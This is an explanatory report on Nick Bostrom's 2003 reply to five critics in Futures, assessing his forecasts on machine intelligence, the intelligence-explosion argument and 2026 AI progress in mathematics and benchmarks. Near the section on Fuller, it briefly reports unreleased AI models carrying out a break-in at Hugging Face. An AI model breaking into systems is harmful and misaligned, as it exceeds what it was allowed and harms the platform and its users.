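# Nick Bostrom's "Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously: Reply to My Critics" (2003)

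## The article, the five commentators and the three claims

In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* (2003), the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom replies to five commentators on his earlier article about artificial intelligence (AI). The journal *Futures* published that article, which Bostrom calls his target article, with the commentaries in volume 35, issue 7, and the reply in issue 8, on pages 901 to 906. Bostrom defends three claims in the reply: that machines have a substantial chance of outsmarting humans within 50 years, that the effects would be immense, and that the prospect therefore deserves serious attention.

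Bostrom opened the target article, *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), by admitting that AI had a long record of broken promises and that no computer yet resembled an intelligent machine. He used "intelligent" to mean having general-purpose abilities like those of people, rather than skill at one task such as chess. A machine that has those abilities to a human standard has human-level machine intelligence. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Bostrom expected machines to pass the human level soon after reaching it, so he treated the date for reaching it as roughly the date for passing it. He wrote of human-level machines within half a century in his summary, and of greater-than-human machines within the same period in his conclusion.

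One commentator, Anne Jenkins, took the word "outsmart" in Bostrom's title to suggest machines that plot against people. Bostrom conceded that the title was poorly chosen in this respect. He needed the word only in the sense of "surpass". He also took no position on whether such machines would be conscious.

### From a website to a journal

Bostrom dates the writing of the target article to 1999, years before *Futures* printed it, and the version on his website carries a copyright date of 2000. He was then finishing a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 1996 master's thesis in computational neuroscience and a 1998 paper, "How Long Before Superintelligence?". The thesis helps explain why the article relies so heavily on copying the brain. He taught at Yale from 2000 to 2002 and took up a postdoctoral fellowship at Oxford in 2003, so he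 was still near the start of his career when his critics responded that year. The Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed at Oxford, was founded in 2005, and *Superintelligence*, the book that made him widely known, came out in 2014.

Because of the delay, Graham Molitor, one of the commentators, could point out that there were already supercomputers faster than the one Bostrom had named as the most powerful. Bostrom answered that he had written in 1999 and that computing power had since kept growing as predicted. The delay also makes the fifty-year deadline slightly unclear, since it falls in 2049 counting from the writing of the article and in 2053 counting from the reply. The difference matters little, because the article also refers to 2050 and to the mid-21st century.

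*The World in 2050* (Bostrom, 2000), a companion essay, appeared on the website with the same copyright date. In it, Bostrom imagines a broadcast on 14 August 2050 in which a host questions the chief executive of Cisco, the technology editor of *The Economist* and a philosophy professor from New York University. He chose a dialogue so that he could present conflicting views. Most of the discussion concerns molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical ability to build things with atomic precision, and the worldwide surveillance that keeps it from people who would misuse it.

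The essay comes close to making an assumption that Bostrom warned against in the target article. There he said that any picture of 2050 which simply postulates the absence of human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well prove false. None of the essay's guests mentions a machine as intelligent as a person, and the philosopher on the panel says that humanity still needs greater-than-human intelligence to defend itself against nanotechnological attack. The guests discuss uploading, which means scanning a particular brain in detail and simulating it on a computer, as something still to come. Betting markets in the story give better than even odds that someone will revive a frozen human brain within three years, probably by uploading.

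Bostrom explained in a postscript that external constraints had shaped the essay, including a requirement to set it in 2050, and he asked readers not to put too much weight on the timeline. It would be unfair to treat the dialogue as his forecast, but it does suggest that around 2000 he found a 2050 without such machines worth imagining in some detail. That fits the cautious conclusion of the target article better than the bolder wording of the reply.

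### The journal and the commentators

*Futures* is a peer-reviewed journal of futures studies, the academic field that examines possible and desirable futures and how people plan for them. It began in 1968 and helped to start the debate on sustainable development in the 1970s. According to the contents list at the Koninklijke Bibliotheek, the national library of the Netherlands, Bostrom's article appeared in issue 7 with papers on industrial hazards in industrializing countries, environmental activism, and the images of the future held by young people in Taiwan and the United States. These topics suggest that the journal's readers were used to asking who gains from a technology and who is harmed by it. Several of the objections to Bostrom raise that question, and few discuss how an AI program might work.

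The first commentary in printed order was "Outsmarting Turing" (pages 765–768) by Jerome (Jerry) Ravetz. Ravetz, born in 1929, trained as a mathematician and became a philosopher of science, best known for the book *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971). He and Silvio Funtowicz developed the idea of "post-normal science", which they set out in *Futures* in 1993. According to *Post-Normal Science*, a blog post from the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a forecasting organisation, some policy questions have a scientific core but no textbook answer, because the facts are uncertain and people disagree about values while the decision cannot wait. Ravetz objected to Bostrom that anyone who knows how often computer systems malfunction will stop fantasising about ever smarter machines.

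Steve Fuller followed with "When history outsmarts computers" (769–772). Fuller is an American philosopher and sociologist at the University of Warwick who works on social epistemology, the study of how societies produce and distribute knowledge. He founded the field's first journal in 1987. His objection was about who would have access to the machines.

Graham T.T. Molitor, a forecaster with his own method, wrote "Would machines actually cope?" (773–778). In August 2003 the Journal of Futures Studies published his article "Molitor Forecasting Model", on the key dimensions for plotting patterns of change.

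Anne Jenkins wrote the longest commentary, "Artificial intelligence and the real world" (779–786). The library's listing has "Anne" as her first name, but the web text of the reply has "Ellen" in the body and the initial "S." in the references. The listing is the better authority, because the web text looks like an uncorrected draft, with question marks in place of the commentaries' page numbers. Bostrom doesn't mention her field or position.

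Rakesh Kapoor wrote the last commentary, "When humans outsmart themselves" (787–791), in which he asked whether anyone should want such machines. The publisher's notice for his book *The Restless Futurist* (2019) describes him as the founder of Alternative Futures, a research group that works on development and social change, and as an associate editor of *Futures*. He directed the World Futures Studies Federation from 2008 to 2014.

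A sixth piece, "AI: man, machines and love" by E. Komninou (793–798), comes directly after Kapoor's, but Komninou was not one of the critics Bostrom was answering. Bostrom thanks "the five commentators", calls Kapoor the last of them and never mentions Komninou. The piece's subject and position suggest that it belonged to the symposium, and the editors may have added it as a commentary that Bostrom had not seen when he wrote. They may also have placed a separate essay on AI next to the symposium. The listing has no section headings to show which they did.

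This report takes the views of all five commentators from Bostrom's quotations and paraphrases, which may not represent them fairly, since he was arguing against them and chose what to quote. The commentaries fill 27 pages and his reply only six, so the reply leaves out most of what the critics wrote, possibly including their best arguments.

### Who disputed what

Bostrom opens the reply by numbering his three claims and then sorts most of his critics by them. Claim (1), the timing claim, is that people should assign substantial probability to machines outsmarting humans within 50 years. Claim (2), the consequences claim, is that this would immensely affect many areas of human concern. Claim (3), the attention claim, is that the scenario therefore deserves serious attention.

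| Critic | Timing claim | Consequences claim | Attention claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravetz | Rejects it in one passage, seems to allow the possibility in another | No objection recorded | Seems to accept it: calls the article useful as a warning |
| Fuller | Accepts | Seems to reject | Seems to reject |
| Molitor | Seems to accept | Seems to accept | Seems to accept |
| Jenkins | Rejects | No objection recorded | Accepts, though Bostrom later hints otherwise |
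| Kapoor | No objection recorded | No objection recorded | No objection recorded |

The table shows less disagreement than the title "Reply to My Critics" suggests. Only Jenkins plainly rejects the timing claim, and only Fuller disputes the consequences claim.

Bostrom is not quite consistent about Jenkins. He first says that she agrees with the attention claim. Later he quotes her advice to make sure that we really are threatened before we feel threatened or tell others to, and her thought that an ability to "just be" might separate humans from thinking machines. He calls this a poor ground for rejecting the attention claim and finds it disconcerting that at least one commentator appears to think otherwise. That commentator is almost certainly Jenkins. She may have held that the subject deserves study but that alarm is premature, which is a coherent position that Bostrom's three claims don't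 cover.

Kapoor fits the scheme even less well. His row records no objection, but he may have been the most hostile of the five, since he thought the whole development undesirable. None of the three claims is that intelligent machines would be good, so a critic who believes that they are coming, that they will change everything and that this is a disaster counts as agreeing with Bostrom on all three.

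The word "therefore" in the attention claim marks it as a conclusion from the other two. How much attention a possible event deserves depends roughly on how likely it is and how much it would change. If either is close to zero, the event deserves little attention. Fuller doubted the effects, so he could accept the timing claim and still see no reason for concern. Jenkins could reject the timing claim and still accept the attention claim, because a smaller chance of an enormous change, or the same change a century later, can be worth thinking about now.

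### From "no warrant for dismissing" to "substantial probability"

Bostrom presents the timing claim as one he had already defended in the target article. In that article, however, he drew the weaker conclusion that there is "currently no warrant for dismissing the possibility" of greater-than-human machines within fifty years, and that this possibility merits serious attention.

To support the weaker statement, Bostrom had to show that nobody has a good reason to rule out intelligent machines, and the target article does this fairly well. The failure of past predictions does not prove that future ones will fail, and how frightening the prospect is has no bearing on whether it is possible. Human brains exist, so some physical system can produce human-level intelligence. Someone who knew nothing else could accept all of this and still not know whether the chance of such machines was 2 percent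 or 60 percent.

Claiming a "substantial probability" also requires positive reasons to expect the machines by a certain date, and neither text gives a figure for that probability. According to the target article, the machines require hardware, software, and input and output devices such as cameras and robotic arms. The probability of having all three by 2050 is the probability of the hardware, times the probability of the software given the hardware, times the probability of the devices given both. Bostrom held that the devices already existed and that the hardware would almost certainly arrive in time. If, for illustration, the devices are assigned a probability of 1 and the hardware 0.95, the result is 0.95 times the probability of the software, so the timing claim depends almost entirely on software. Bostrom was most careful about this part. He wrote that the time needed is hard to analyse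 rigorously, and he offered "general plausibility-arguments" for why two approaches could work. Those arguments give a reason not to dismiss the approaches, but they don't establish how long the work will take.

Spreading belief evenly over everything one cannot rule out is an unreliable way to get from the weaker statement to the stronger one, because the result depends on how one divides up the future. If the options are "within fifty years" and "later or never", the first gets a probability of one half. If one divides the next thousand years into twenty half-centuries instead, the first half-century gets 5 percent, or less if some probability is reserved for "never".

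In fairness to Bostrom, he makes stronger claims elsewhere in the target article than in its conclusion. In the summary, he writes that human-level machine intelligence "might well appear" within half a century, and he mentions recent books and articles in which leading researchers in AI and robotics projected the same. Expert forecasts are relevant evidence because they concern when such machines will appear.

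Bostrom probably did not need the stronger claim to argue that intelligent machines deserve some attention. If the effects would be as large as he thought, a chance of a few percent would justify some serious study, and in the target article he recommended attention on the basis of the weaker claim. But a great many strange possibilities cannot be ruled out, and a journal like *Futures* cannot cover them all. To rank intelligent machines above the others, Bostrom needed at least a rough idea of how probable they were, and "substantial" gives one.

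The stronger claim is also harder to defend, as Bostrom's answer to Jenkins shows. She had noted that many AI researchers doubted that fully autonomous and conscious AI was possible. Bostrom replied that this "is not inconsistent with" the timing claim, especially as many other researchers did believe it was possible. That is enough to answer someone who wants to dismiss the idea altogether. But expert doubt can be consistent with the timing claim and still make it much less likely, and in this reply he cites the other researchers only as believing that such AI is possible, not as predicting when it will arrive.

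## Could machines outsmart humans within fifty years?

Bostrom says an intelligent machine requires hardware, software, and input and output devices. He could give a numerical forecast only for when the hardware would arrive. His critics raised doubts about all three requirements.

### Hardware

Bostrom used the speed of the human brain to estimate how fast a machine would need to be. The target article gives a typical range of 100 million to 100 billion MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ instructions a second, which he had derived in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). For the upper figure, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections between neurons) each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and rounded the product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, down to 10¹⁷. The lower figure is from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who took the computing a robot needs to detect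 edges in an image, as the human retina does, and scaled it up to a whole brain. That comes to about 1,000 operations a second for each neuron.

The two figures differ a thousandfold because they assume different levels of detail. Simulating every neuron separately would take 10¹⁷ operations a second, but 10¹⁴ would be enough if a more efficient program could do the job of each cluster of a thousand neurons. Bostrom thought the true value could not be much above the upper figure. In a 2005 postscript, however, he calculated that simulating the whole brain in the detail planned by Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM that modelled the electrical behaviour of individual neurons, would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. His estimate therefore assumes that a mind does not depend on that much detail.

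Bostrom started his forecast from Blue Gene, a supercomputer that IBM expected to finish around 2005 and to run at over 1 billion MIPS, or 10¹⁵ instructions a second. The upper estimate of the brain's computing power is a hundred times that. A hundredfold rise takes about 6.6 doublings, or a little over 13 years at two years per doubling, a rate Bostrom called conservative. He therefore wrote that computers would reach the upper estimate "before 2019".

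The forecast date depends heavily on IBM's Blue Gene. The fastest machine Bostrom knew of in 1999 ran at about 10 million MIPS, a ten-thousandth of the speed needed. If speed doubled every two years, as the forecast otherwise assumes, closing that gap would take about 26.6 years, until around 2026. The forecast date is some seven years earlier because it assumes IBM would achieve a hundredfold increase in six years, more than twice as fast as the doubling rule allows.

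IBM missed the target. In the November 2005 edition of the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, TOP500 (2005) listed BlueGene/L first at 280.6 teraflops (trillion calculations a second), about 28 percent of the planned speed. Another IBM machine, Roadrunner, was the first to pass 10¹⁵ calculations a second, reaching 1.026 petaflops in 2008 (TOP500, 2008). The forecast for the upper estimate still came true on time. In June 2018, TOP500 (2018) listed Summit at 122.3 petaflops, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second. Speeds had risen 119-fold in the ten years since Roadrunner, doubling about every 17 months. Two errors in Bostrom's forecast had roughly cancelled out, because he started from a machine that came late and then assumed growth that was too slow.

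| Operations a second | What the level stands for | Bostrom's forecast | First machine to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Lower brain estimate | 2004 to 2008 | BlueGene/L, 2005 |
| 10¹⁵ | Blue Gene as planned | Around 2005 | Roadrunner, 2008 |
| 10¹⁷ | Upper brain estimate | Before 2019 | Summit, 2018 |
| 2 × 10¹⁹ | Whole brain in Blue Brain's detail | None | None on the TOP500 by November 2026 |

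The comparison is rough, because Bostrom counted instructions and the ranking counts floating-point operations. *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier*, from OSTI, the US energy department's technical information office, defines a flop/s as one double-precision floating-point operation (arithmetic on numbers with many digits) per second. A single instruction may trigger several such operations or none. Even a tenfold error would shift the date by less than seven years at Bostrom's rate of doubling, which matters little for a mid-century deadline.

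By November 2026 the record was 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is 22 times the upper estimate for the brain, but only about a ninth of what a simulation at Blue Brain's level of detail would require. The ranking has also become a poorer guide to the computing power available for AI, because much of the new hardware now goes to AI data centres, as Shilov (2026) reports in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*.

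Jenkins objected to using such figures. She noted that intelligence is hard to measure, and charged that AI developers and Bostrom nevertheless equate it with processing power and speed. Bostrom answered that he had used the brain's speed only to estimate what hardware could replicate human thinking, and that intelligence, however one defines it, would also depend on the software. That is a fair account of the target article, but the way he wrote about the past gave Jenkins's suspicion some basis. In the 1998 paper he remarked that the computers of the seventies had about the power of insects and "achieved approximately insect-level intelligence". In the target article he likewise blamed the failure of early AI on "pitifully inadequate" hardware. Hardware that weak may well have guaranteed failure, but it doesn't follow that strong hardware makes success likely.

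Molitor's two remarks do less to weaken Bostrom's case. He was right about faster supercomputers. Japan's Earth Simulator, at 35.86 teraflops, led five consecutive lists of the fastest supercomputers until November 2004, according to InternetNews' *IBM Grabs Top 3 on Supercomputing List*. But that speed is close to what the record would have been in 2003 if it had doubled every two years from 1999. Molitor also seems to have repeated the idea that people use only a small part of their brain capacity. Bostrom called this a persistent myth, because all parts of the brain are constantly active and every part that scientists have investigated seems to do something. If the myth were true, it would help Bostrom's case, because a machine would need only a tenth of the speed to match people who thought with a tenth of their brains.

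### Input and output

In the target article, Bostrom dealt with input and output in three sentences, saying this part was trivial because computers already had video cameras, speakers and robotic arms. Jenkins called that Bostrom's "by far most astounding claim". In her view, it equated signal processing with human experience, even though people experience things through cultural and social frameworks, and emotion shapes what they perceive and think.

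Bostrom denied assuming this. He granted that human sensory experience was far richer than anything the devices of the time could give a computer. But people with severe sensory or motor deficits can still develop normal mental faculties, especially if the deficits began early in life. They do so with much less input than a computer can receive, since computers can take in sharp video, stereo sound and even infrared. He therefore thought a shortage of input was unlikely to hold machines back.

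The example proves less about machines than Bostrom needed. It shows that a human brain can develop normally on very little input, but that brain is the product of a long evolution and is ready at birth to learn from other people. A child who can neither see nor hear still has touch, smell, hunger and pain, and usually has carers who spend years finding ways to communicate, none of which a camera provides. The argument applies to a machine only if its software already does what an infant's brain does and someone does the carers' job. Bostrom proposed copying the brain, so the argument works quite well for his plan, but it moves Jenkins's problem from the devices to the software.

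Bostrom's 1998 paper has better evidence on this point than the reply does. When experimenters rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom inferred that much of the cortex is a general-purpose learner, so engineers might need to copy only a few learning rules and a fairly simple starting structure. He acknowledged exceptions, such as people who lose the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. They can no longer learn new facts, and no other region takes over. Whales and dolphins also have bigger cortices than humans but lack human-level language. Bostrom guessed that a few simple differences explain this, which is plausible, but engineers would still have to find out what they are.

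Bostrom answered similarly on emotion, saying that he had not meant emotions were unimportant and that a machine modelled on the brain would have them to the extent that they help it function at a human level. This again depends on copying the brain. The timing claim is about what machines can do, so doubts about machine consciousness count against it only if some of those abilities require consciousness. Neither Jenkins, as Bostrom quotes her, nor Bostrom argues that point.

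Large language models have since provided evidence on how much bodily experience a machine needs. They have no childhood and usually no body, and they learn mostly from text that people wrote, yet by 2026 they were solving open problems in mathematics. Jenkins was right that culture matters, but the models could absorb a great deal of it from text.

Machines have made less progress in seeing. Mark Humphrys, in an essay on the AI of the period, complained that researchers had skipped the problems toddlers grapple with and gone straight to chess and theorem proving. Those turned out to be easy for computers, while walking and getting around were "unbelievably difficult". That pattern partly remains. AI models showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions chosen because people find them easy. The AI company Elorian gives examples in *Introducing Humanity's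 Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT 6 Astra were each asked three times whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf with visible gaps, and they answered wrongly every time. When shown plough chains pulled taut by horses, all three models answered that the chains hung slack.

Elorian picked these examples to make a point, so they are weak evidence of how often such errors occur. They do show that the models received the whole picture and misjudged what was in it, which supports Bostrom's point about the devices and Jenkins's point about the gap between a signal and an experience. The tests don't show whether a body would help, because they don't compare models that have handled books and chains with models that have only seen pictures of them.

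### Software

Bostrom noted that Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, shared Ravetz's doubts about malfunctioning computer systems. The fullest version of the objection is in Lanier's *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), in which he described "a reverse Moore's Law", with software getting slower and more bloated as processors got faster. His laptop ten years earlier had taken about an hour to index its files for searching, while his new one needed all night despite being far faster in every respect.

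Lanier gave several reasons. Doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. Parts of a system improve at different rates, so a disk's capacity can outgrow the speed of the connection that reads it. Old code piles up, and programmers in a hurry make the work harder for those who come after them. Above all, software is brittle and "breaks before it bends". Lanier conceded that speech recognition and translation had improved. He asked whether software is unwieldy only because people write it badly or because of something in its nature, and he called this the most important question about humanity's future if the predictions of intelligent machines had any credibility.

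Bostrom replied that Ravetz's argument works at best against classical AI, in which programmers write out a system's knowledge and rules. Even there, he said, it needs qualification, because classical AI was still making progress, though slowly. Brains work well in most circumstances despite having unreliable parts in a somewhat haphazard arrangement, and an AI modelled on them could tolerate errors in the same way. He added that Ravetz had given no compelling reason to dismiss such approaches, or even to think that classical AI would fail within 50 years.

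This is a good answer to Ravetz's remark as quoted, but Lanier had already considered neural networks. He wrote that some of his colleagues expected a network running on an ordinary computer to eventually grow big and fast enough to have a moment of insight and rewrite its own operating system. He objected that in every known case, the parts of a system that change quickly cannot change very much. For example, germs adapt quickly to new drugs but would need ages to evolve into owls. Bostrom mentions Lanier only in passing and does not address this argument.

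Bostrom's own plans for the software were to work out how the brain learns or to copy a particular brain. Under the first plan, neuroscientists would learn enough about the brain's lower-level processes and overall layout for programmers to build a system that learns as a toddler does. In 1998 he made "a wild guess" that this knowledge was about fifteen years away. The system would then need an education. If it ran at the speed of a human brain on hardware from 2019, and learned no faster than a child, it would reach an adult's level in the late 2030s. That is still within the fifty years, but later than the hardware forecast alone suggests.

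Brain emulation, or uploading, would not require an understanding of higher thought. In the version that the target article describes, tiny machines take apart a frozen brain and record the position of every neuron and synapse, and the resulting map is used to build a simulation. This would require nanotechnology that did not yet exist, as well as a good model of how each type of neuron behaves. Simulating a whole brain was also far off. In 2005, the Blue Brain project's first goal was to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons, about one ten-millionth of a human brain, within two or three years. In March 2008, Bostrom reported no major breakthrough in general AI and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

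### The AI that arrived

Engineers built the capable AI of 2026 by a third route, training very large artificial neural networks on text, images and computer code that people had produced. The target article allowed for this, saying that there might be other ways "that we have not yet thought of" that would work sooner.

Bostrom had considered the central technique, backpropagation, and set it aside. Backpropagation works backwards from a network's errors to calculate how much each connection contributed, then adjusts the connections. In 1998 he wrote that it suited networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well". It now trains networks with many billions of connections. He also doubted that anyone could provide the detailed corrections it needs outside specialised tasks, but ordinary text turned out to provide them. A language model predicts the next word, and comparing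 its prediction with the actual word gives a correction for every possible output, without a teacher.

So Bostrom's answer to Ravetz has held up better than his two routes. The networks only loosely resemble brains, but they learn rather than follow written rules, and they cope with misspelled or muddled input that would stop a classical program. Lanier's germs and owls seem a poor guide to these networks. Lanier had also qualified his view, saying that faster processors would not be enough "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and the new training methods were such achievements.

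METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and co-authors (2025) timed experienced people on a set of research and software tasks and found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For the best models of early 2025, this "time horizon" was around 50 minutes, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours for public models on a harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If one extends that trend as Bostrom extended Moore's law, models will handle tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours) in a little under two years.

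The trend mainly covers tasks whose answers a computer can check, and METR counts a model as able to do a task even if it fails half the time. Models perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Models also show poor judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

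Ravetz might have felt somewhat vindicated by the results on reliability. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions. The questions came in families of four close variants, and the researchers chose them partly because a failure would be surprising. The best five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less there than with text.

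Simple arithmetic helps explain the fall in the score. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right about 89 percent of the time. Small error rates add up in any long piece of work, and a person who cannot predict the errors has to check everything. Ravetz and Lanier described a different problem. They expected software to get worse, or at least no better, as it grew, but these models have grown enormously and improved.

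Whether machines have already reached the human level depends partly on the measure, as Jenkins could have pointed out. They do much better than most people at mathematics and programming, but worse at judging whether a book will fit on a shelf. Bostrom's standard is general-purpose abilities like those of people, so this weakness counts against them. His timing claim, though, is only that there is a substantial probability of machines reaching that standard by about 2050. In 2003 the case for that claim rested on a hardware forecast and two untried plans for the software. The case is far stronger now, mostly because of a method that Bostrom had expected to fail on large networks.

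## Would superhuman machines change the world if few people had them?

Fuller accepted that machines might outsmart people within fifty years. He doubted that this would matter much, because Bostrom had given no reason to think that ordinary people would have such machines. Bostrom's case for the consequences claim starts from four effects described in his target article.

### The four consequences

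Bostrom argued that artificial minds could exist in great numbers soon after the first was built, because they are programs and copying one costs almost nothing beyond the hardware it runs on. He also expected human-level machines to lead quickly to far more intelligent ones. Progress in other fields, including philosophy, would speed up because machines cleverer than people would do the research. He warned against thinking of these machines as mere tools. A machine with general-purpose intelligence could take the initiative and make its own plans, so economists might come to class it as labour rather than capital.

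Bostrom gave a number only for the jump past the human level. He estimated that fourteen years after reaching it, machines could think more than a hundred times as fast as people. This assumes that computing speed keeps doubling every two years, since seven doublings multiply it by 128. At that speed, the work of a forty-year career would take less than four months.

The calculation assumes that the machine starts at human speed and that computing power keeps doubling. If it doubled every eighteen months, the factor would be about 645; if it doubled every three years, only about 25. The calculation also assumes that twice the computing power means twice the speed of thought, which is doubtful. Supercomputers have gained computing power over the past two decades mainly because their builders added more processors working in parallel. Extra processors let an owner run more copies of a mind,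 but they speed up a single mind only if its work divides into parts that can run at the same time. Some of the added computing power might therefore produce more copies instead of the faster thought that Bostrom expected.

Speed alone doesn't supply better ideas. Bostrom thought those might come from a feedback loop in which machines design cleverer machines, which then design their own successors even faster. The writer Vernor Vinge and others had speculated that this would lead to a "singularity", when progress becomes so rapid that superintelligence arrives within a short time. Bostrom added that returns might instead diminish once researchers had made the easy improvements, and that there was no clear way to predict which would happen. Yet he had just predicted "with great confidence" that machines would vastly surpass people. These statements are consistent only if his confidence came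 mostly from the speed of the hardware.

### Chalmers on the same step

The philosopher David Chalmers examined this step more carefully in *The Singularity*, his reply to a symposium on his own article about it. One of the symposium's 26 contributions was by Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Chalmers split the step in two. Human-level AI leads to AI+, which exceeds the human level, and AI+ leads to AI++, which is as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse. He allowed decades for each part, and centuries for reaching human-level AI. He made the whole argument conditional on there being no "defeaters", such as a catastrophe, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build successors.

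Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that if each generation of machines improves by less than the one before, the total improvement can approach a limit. For example, if each gain is half the previous one, the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2. Chalmers replied that he had defined his series so that every generation gains at least a fixed amount, δ. In that case, *n* generations gain at least *n*δ, so the total can grow without limit.

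That answers McDermott's formal point, but it leaves open whether real machines would gain a fixed amount each time. Chalmers called the underlying assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that a designer whose intelligence is greater by δ can design systems whose intelligence is greater by δ. He had no conclusive argument that AI++ was possible, thought his case might depend largely on this thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. A teacher in one of his audiences parodied the argument by saying that teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher" could train still better teachers, causing a "teaching explosion". Chalmers took the comparison seriously, since a teacher who is 10 percent better than another does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10 percent better.

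Like Bostrom, Chalmers could argue that even without better software, machines could far surpass people through speed and numbers. His example was far more extreme than Bostrom's. He imagined a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had achieved in five years. Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so even a team of hundreds of machines would have to run 158 million times as fast as people. Their speed would have to double a little over 27 times, which would take about 54 years at Bostrom's rate.

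### Fuller's critical mass

None of this persuaded Fuller, who accused Bostrom of seeing elites as the leaders of history, which he considered a common fallacy among futurologists. Fuller thought history depends on knowledge available to a "critical mass of reasonably well-resourced people" whose pursuits reinforce one another. He would take Bostrom's concerns more seriously if he had some reason to think that middle-class people across the globe would have ready access to superhuman computers.

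Bostrom answered that elites, ordinary people and the disinherited can each influence history at different times. This is plausible, and Fuller's own example, the recent wave of global terrorism, partly supports it. The hijackers of September 2001 used airliners and flying lessons that any paying customer could get, which fits Fuller's idea that widely available knowledge matters, but there were only nineteen of them. Nuclear weapons are a harder case for Fuller, because a handful of governments have them and they have shaped world politics since 1945. He could say that such things matter only through the reactions of millions of people, but millions could also react to a machine they don't own.

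Bostrom argued that cheap copying would widen access to AIs, but admitted that he did not know how long it would take for a critical mass of people to have their own. Even if a program is cheap to copy, its owner can still keep it private. Bostrom's own article offered a better argument. The number of people with access matters most for a tool, which does nothing until somebody uses it, whereas an agent can act without many users. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that unreleased models were responsible for the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hardly anyone outside the company that built those models could have used them.

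Bostrom mainly argued that a few AIs could affect everyone through their inventions. They might design a molecular assembler, a hypothetical machine that builds products, including copies of itself, with atomic precision. Assemblers could multiply cheaply and then make anything from food and spaceships to weapons of mass destruction. They could also make computers to run more AIs. Bostrom gave no copying time, but if an assembler needed one day to copy itself, one could become a billion in thirty days. At that rate, factories and supply chains would hardly slow the spread of an invention.

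Nobody has built such an assembler, and without one much of this speed is lost. A new material needs a factory, and a new drug needs clinical trials. The number of AIs can grow only as fast as people can make and power the chips. Bostrom's answer holds up best for inventions that consist of information, such as proofs, programs and ways of breaking codes, which need no factory and cost almost nothing to copy.

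Cryptography may already provide an example. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news headlines, lists a *Washington Post* story that technology firms are speeding up encryption upgrades after the US National Security Agency warned them about an unpublished AI discovery in mathematics. The page labels the story a rumour. If it is true, a result that very few people have seen is changing the security of widely used products.

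Fuller also thought the distinctive feature of computers was the spread of existing machines to more people, who use them for "profit, war, instruction or fun". Bostrom doubted that computers had just one distinctive feature, and replied that their spread does not make truly intelligent machines any less worth studying. Chalmers later gave the same answer to commentators who preferred to discuss the environment or the internet.

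### Problems that have eluded people

Fuller's remaining objection was that people would judge whether the machines were knowers, and perhaps persons, by how they handled problems humans had been unable to solve. He thought that solving familiar problems faster would impress nobody and that, judging by history, the machines' heuristics (rules of thumb for finding solutions) would probably fail on new ones.

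Bostrom replied that a machine copied from the brain could use every heuristic that people use, plus any others discovered later. This shows that such a machine would do at least as well as people on new problems. Fuller had asked for more, since people had failed at the problems he had in mind. A copied brain might fail at them too, even if it worked faster. The argument also doesn't apply to the AI of 2026, which engineers did not copy from the brain.

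Results in mathematics are a more direct answer to Fuller. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it on 20 November 2026 with the company's internal Claude models. Its author, the AI risk researcher Damon Binder, tracked how many of the leading open problems had been solved. According to Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), which summarises and quotes his analysis, his numbers suggest that six months brought as much progress as 25 years of research. Of his top 300 problems, 95 were solved in 2026. AI systems, or people working with them, solved 88, and people working without AI solved seven.

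OpenAI released the largest batch, 372 results, on 6 October. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), 63 percent fully solve a problem and another 27 percent solve special cases. Only 78 are counterexamples, so the model was not just searching for odd cases that break a conjecture. It had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced nothing useful on roughly nine out of ten. Almost all the results came from a single AI agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

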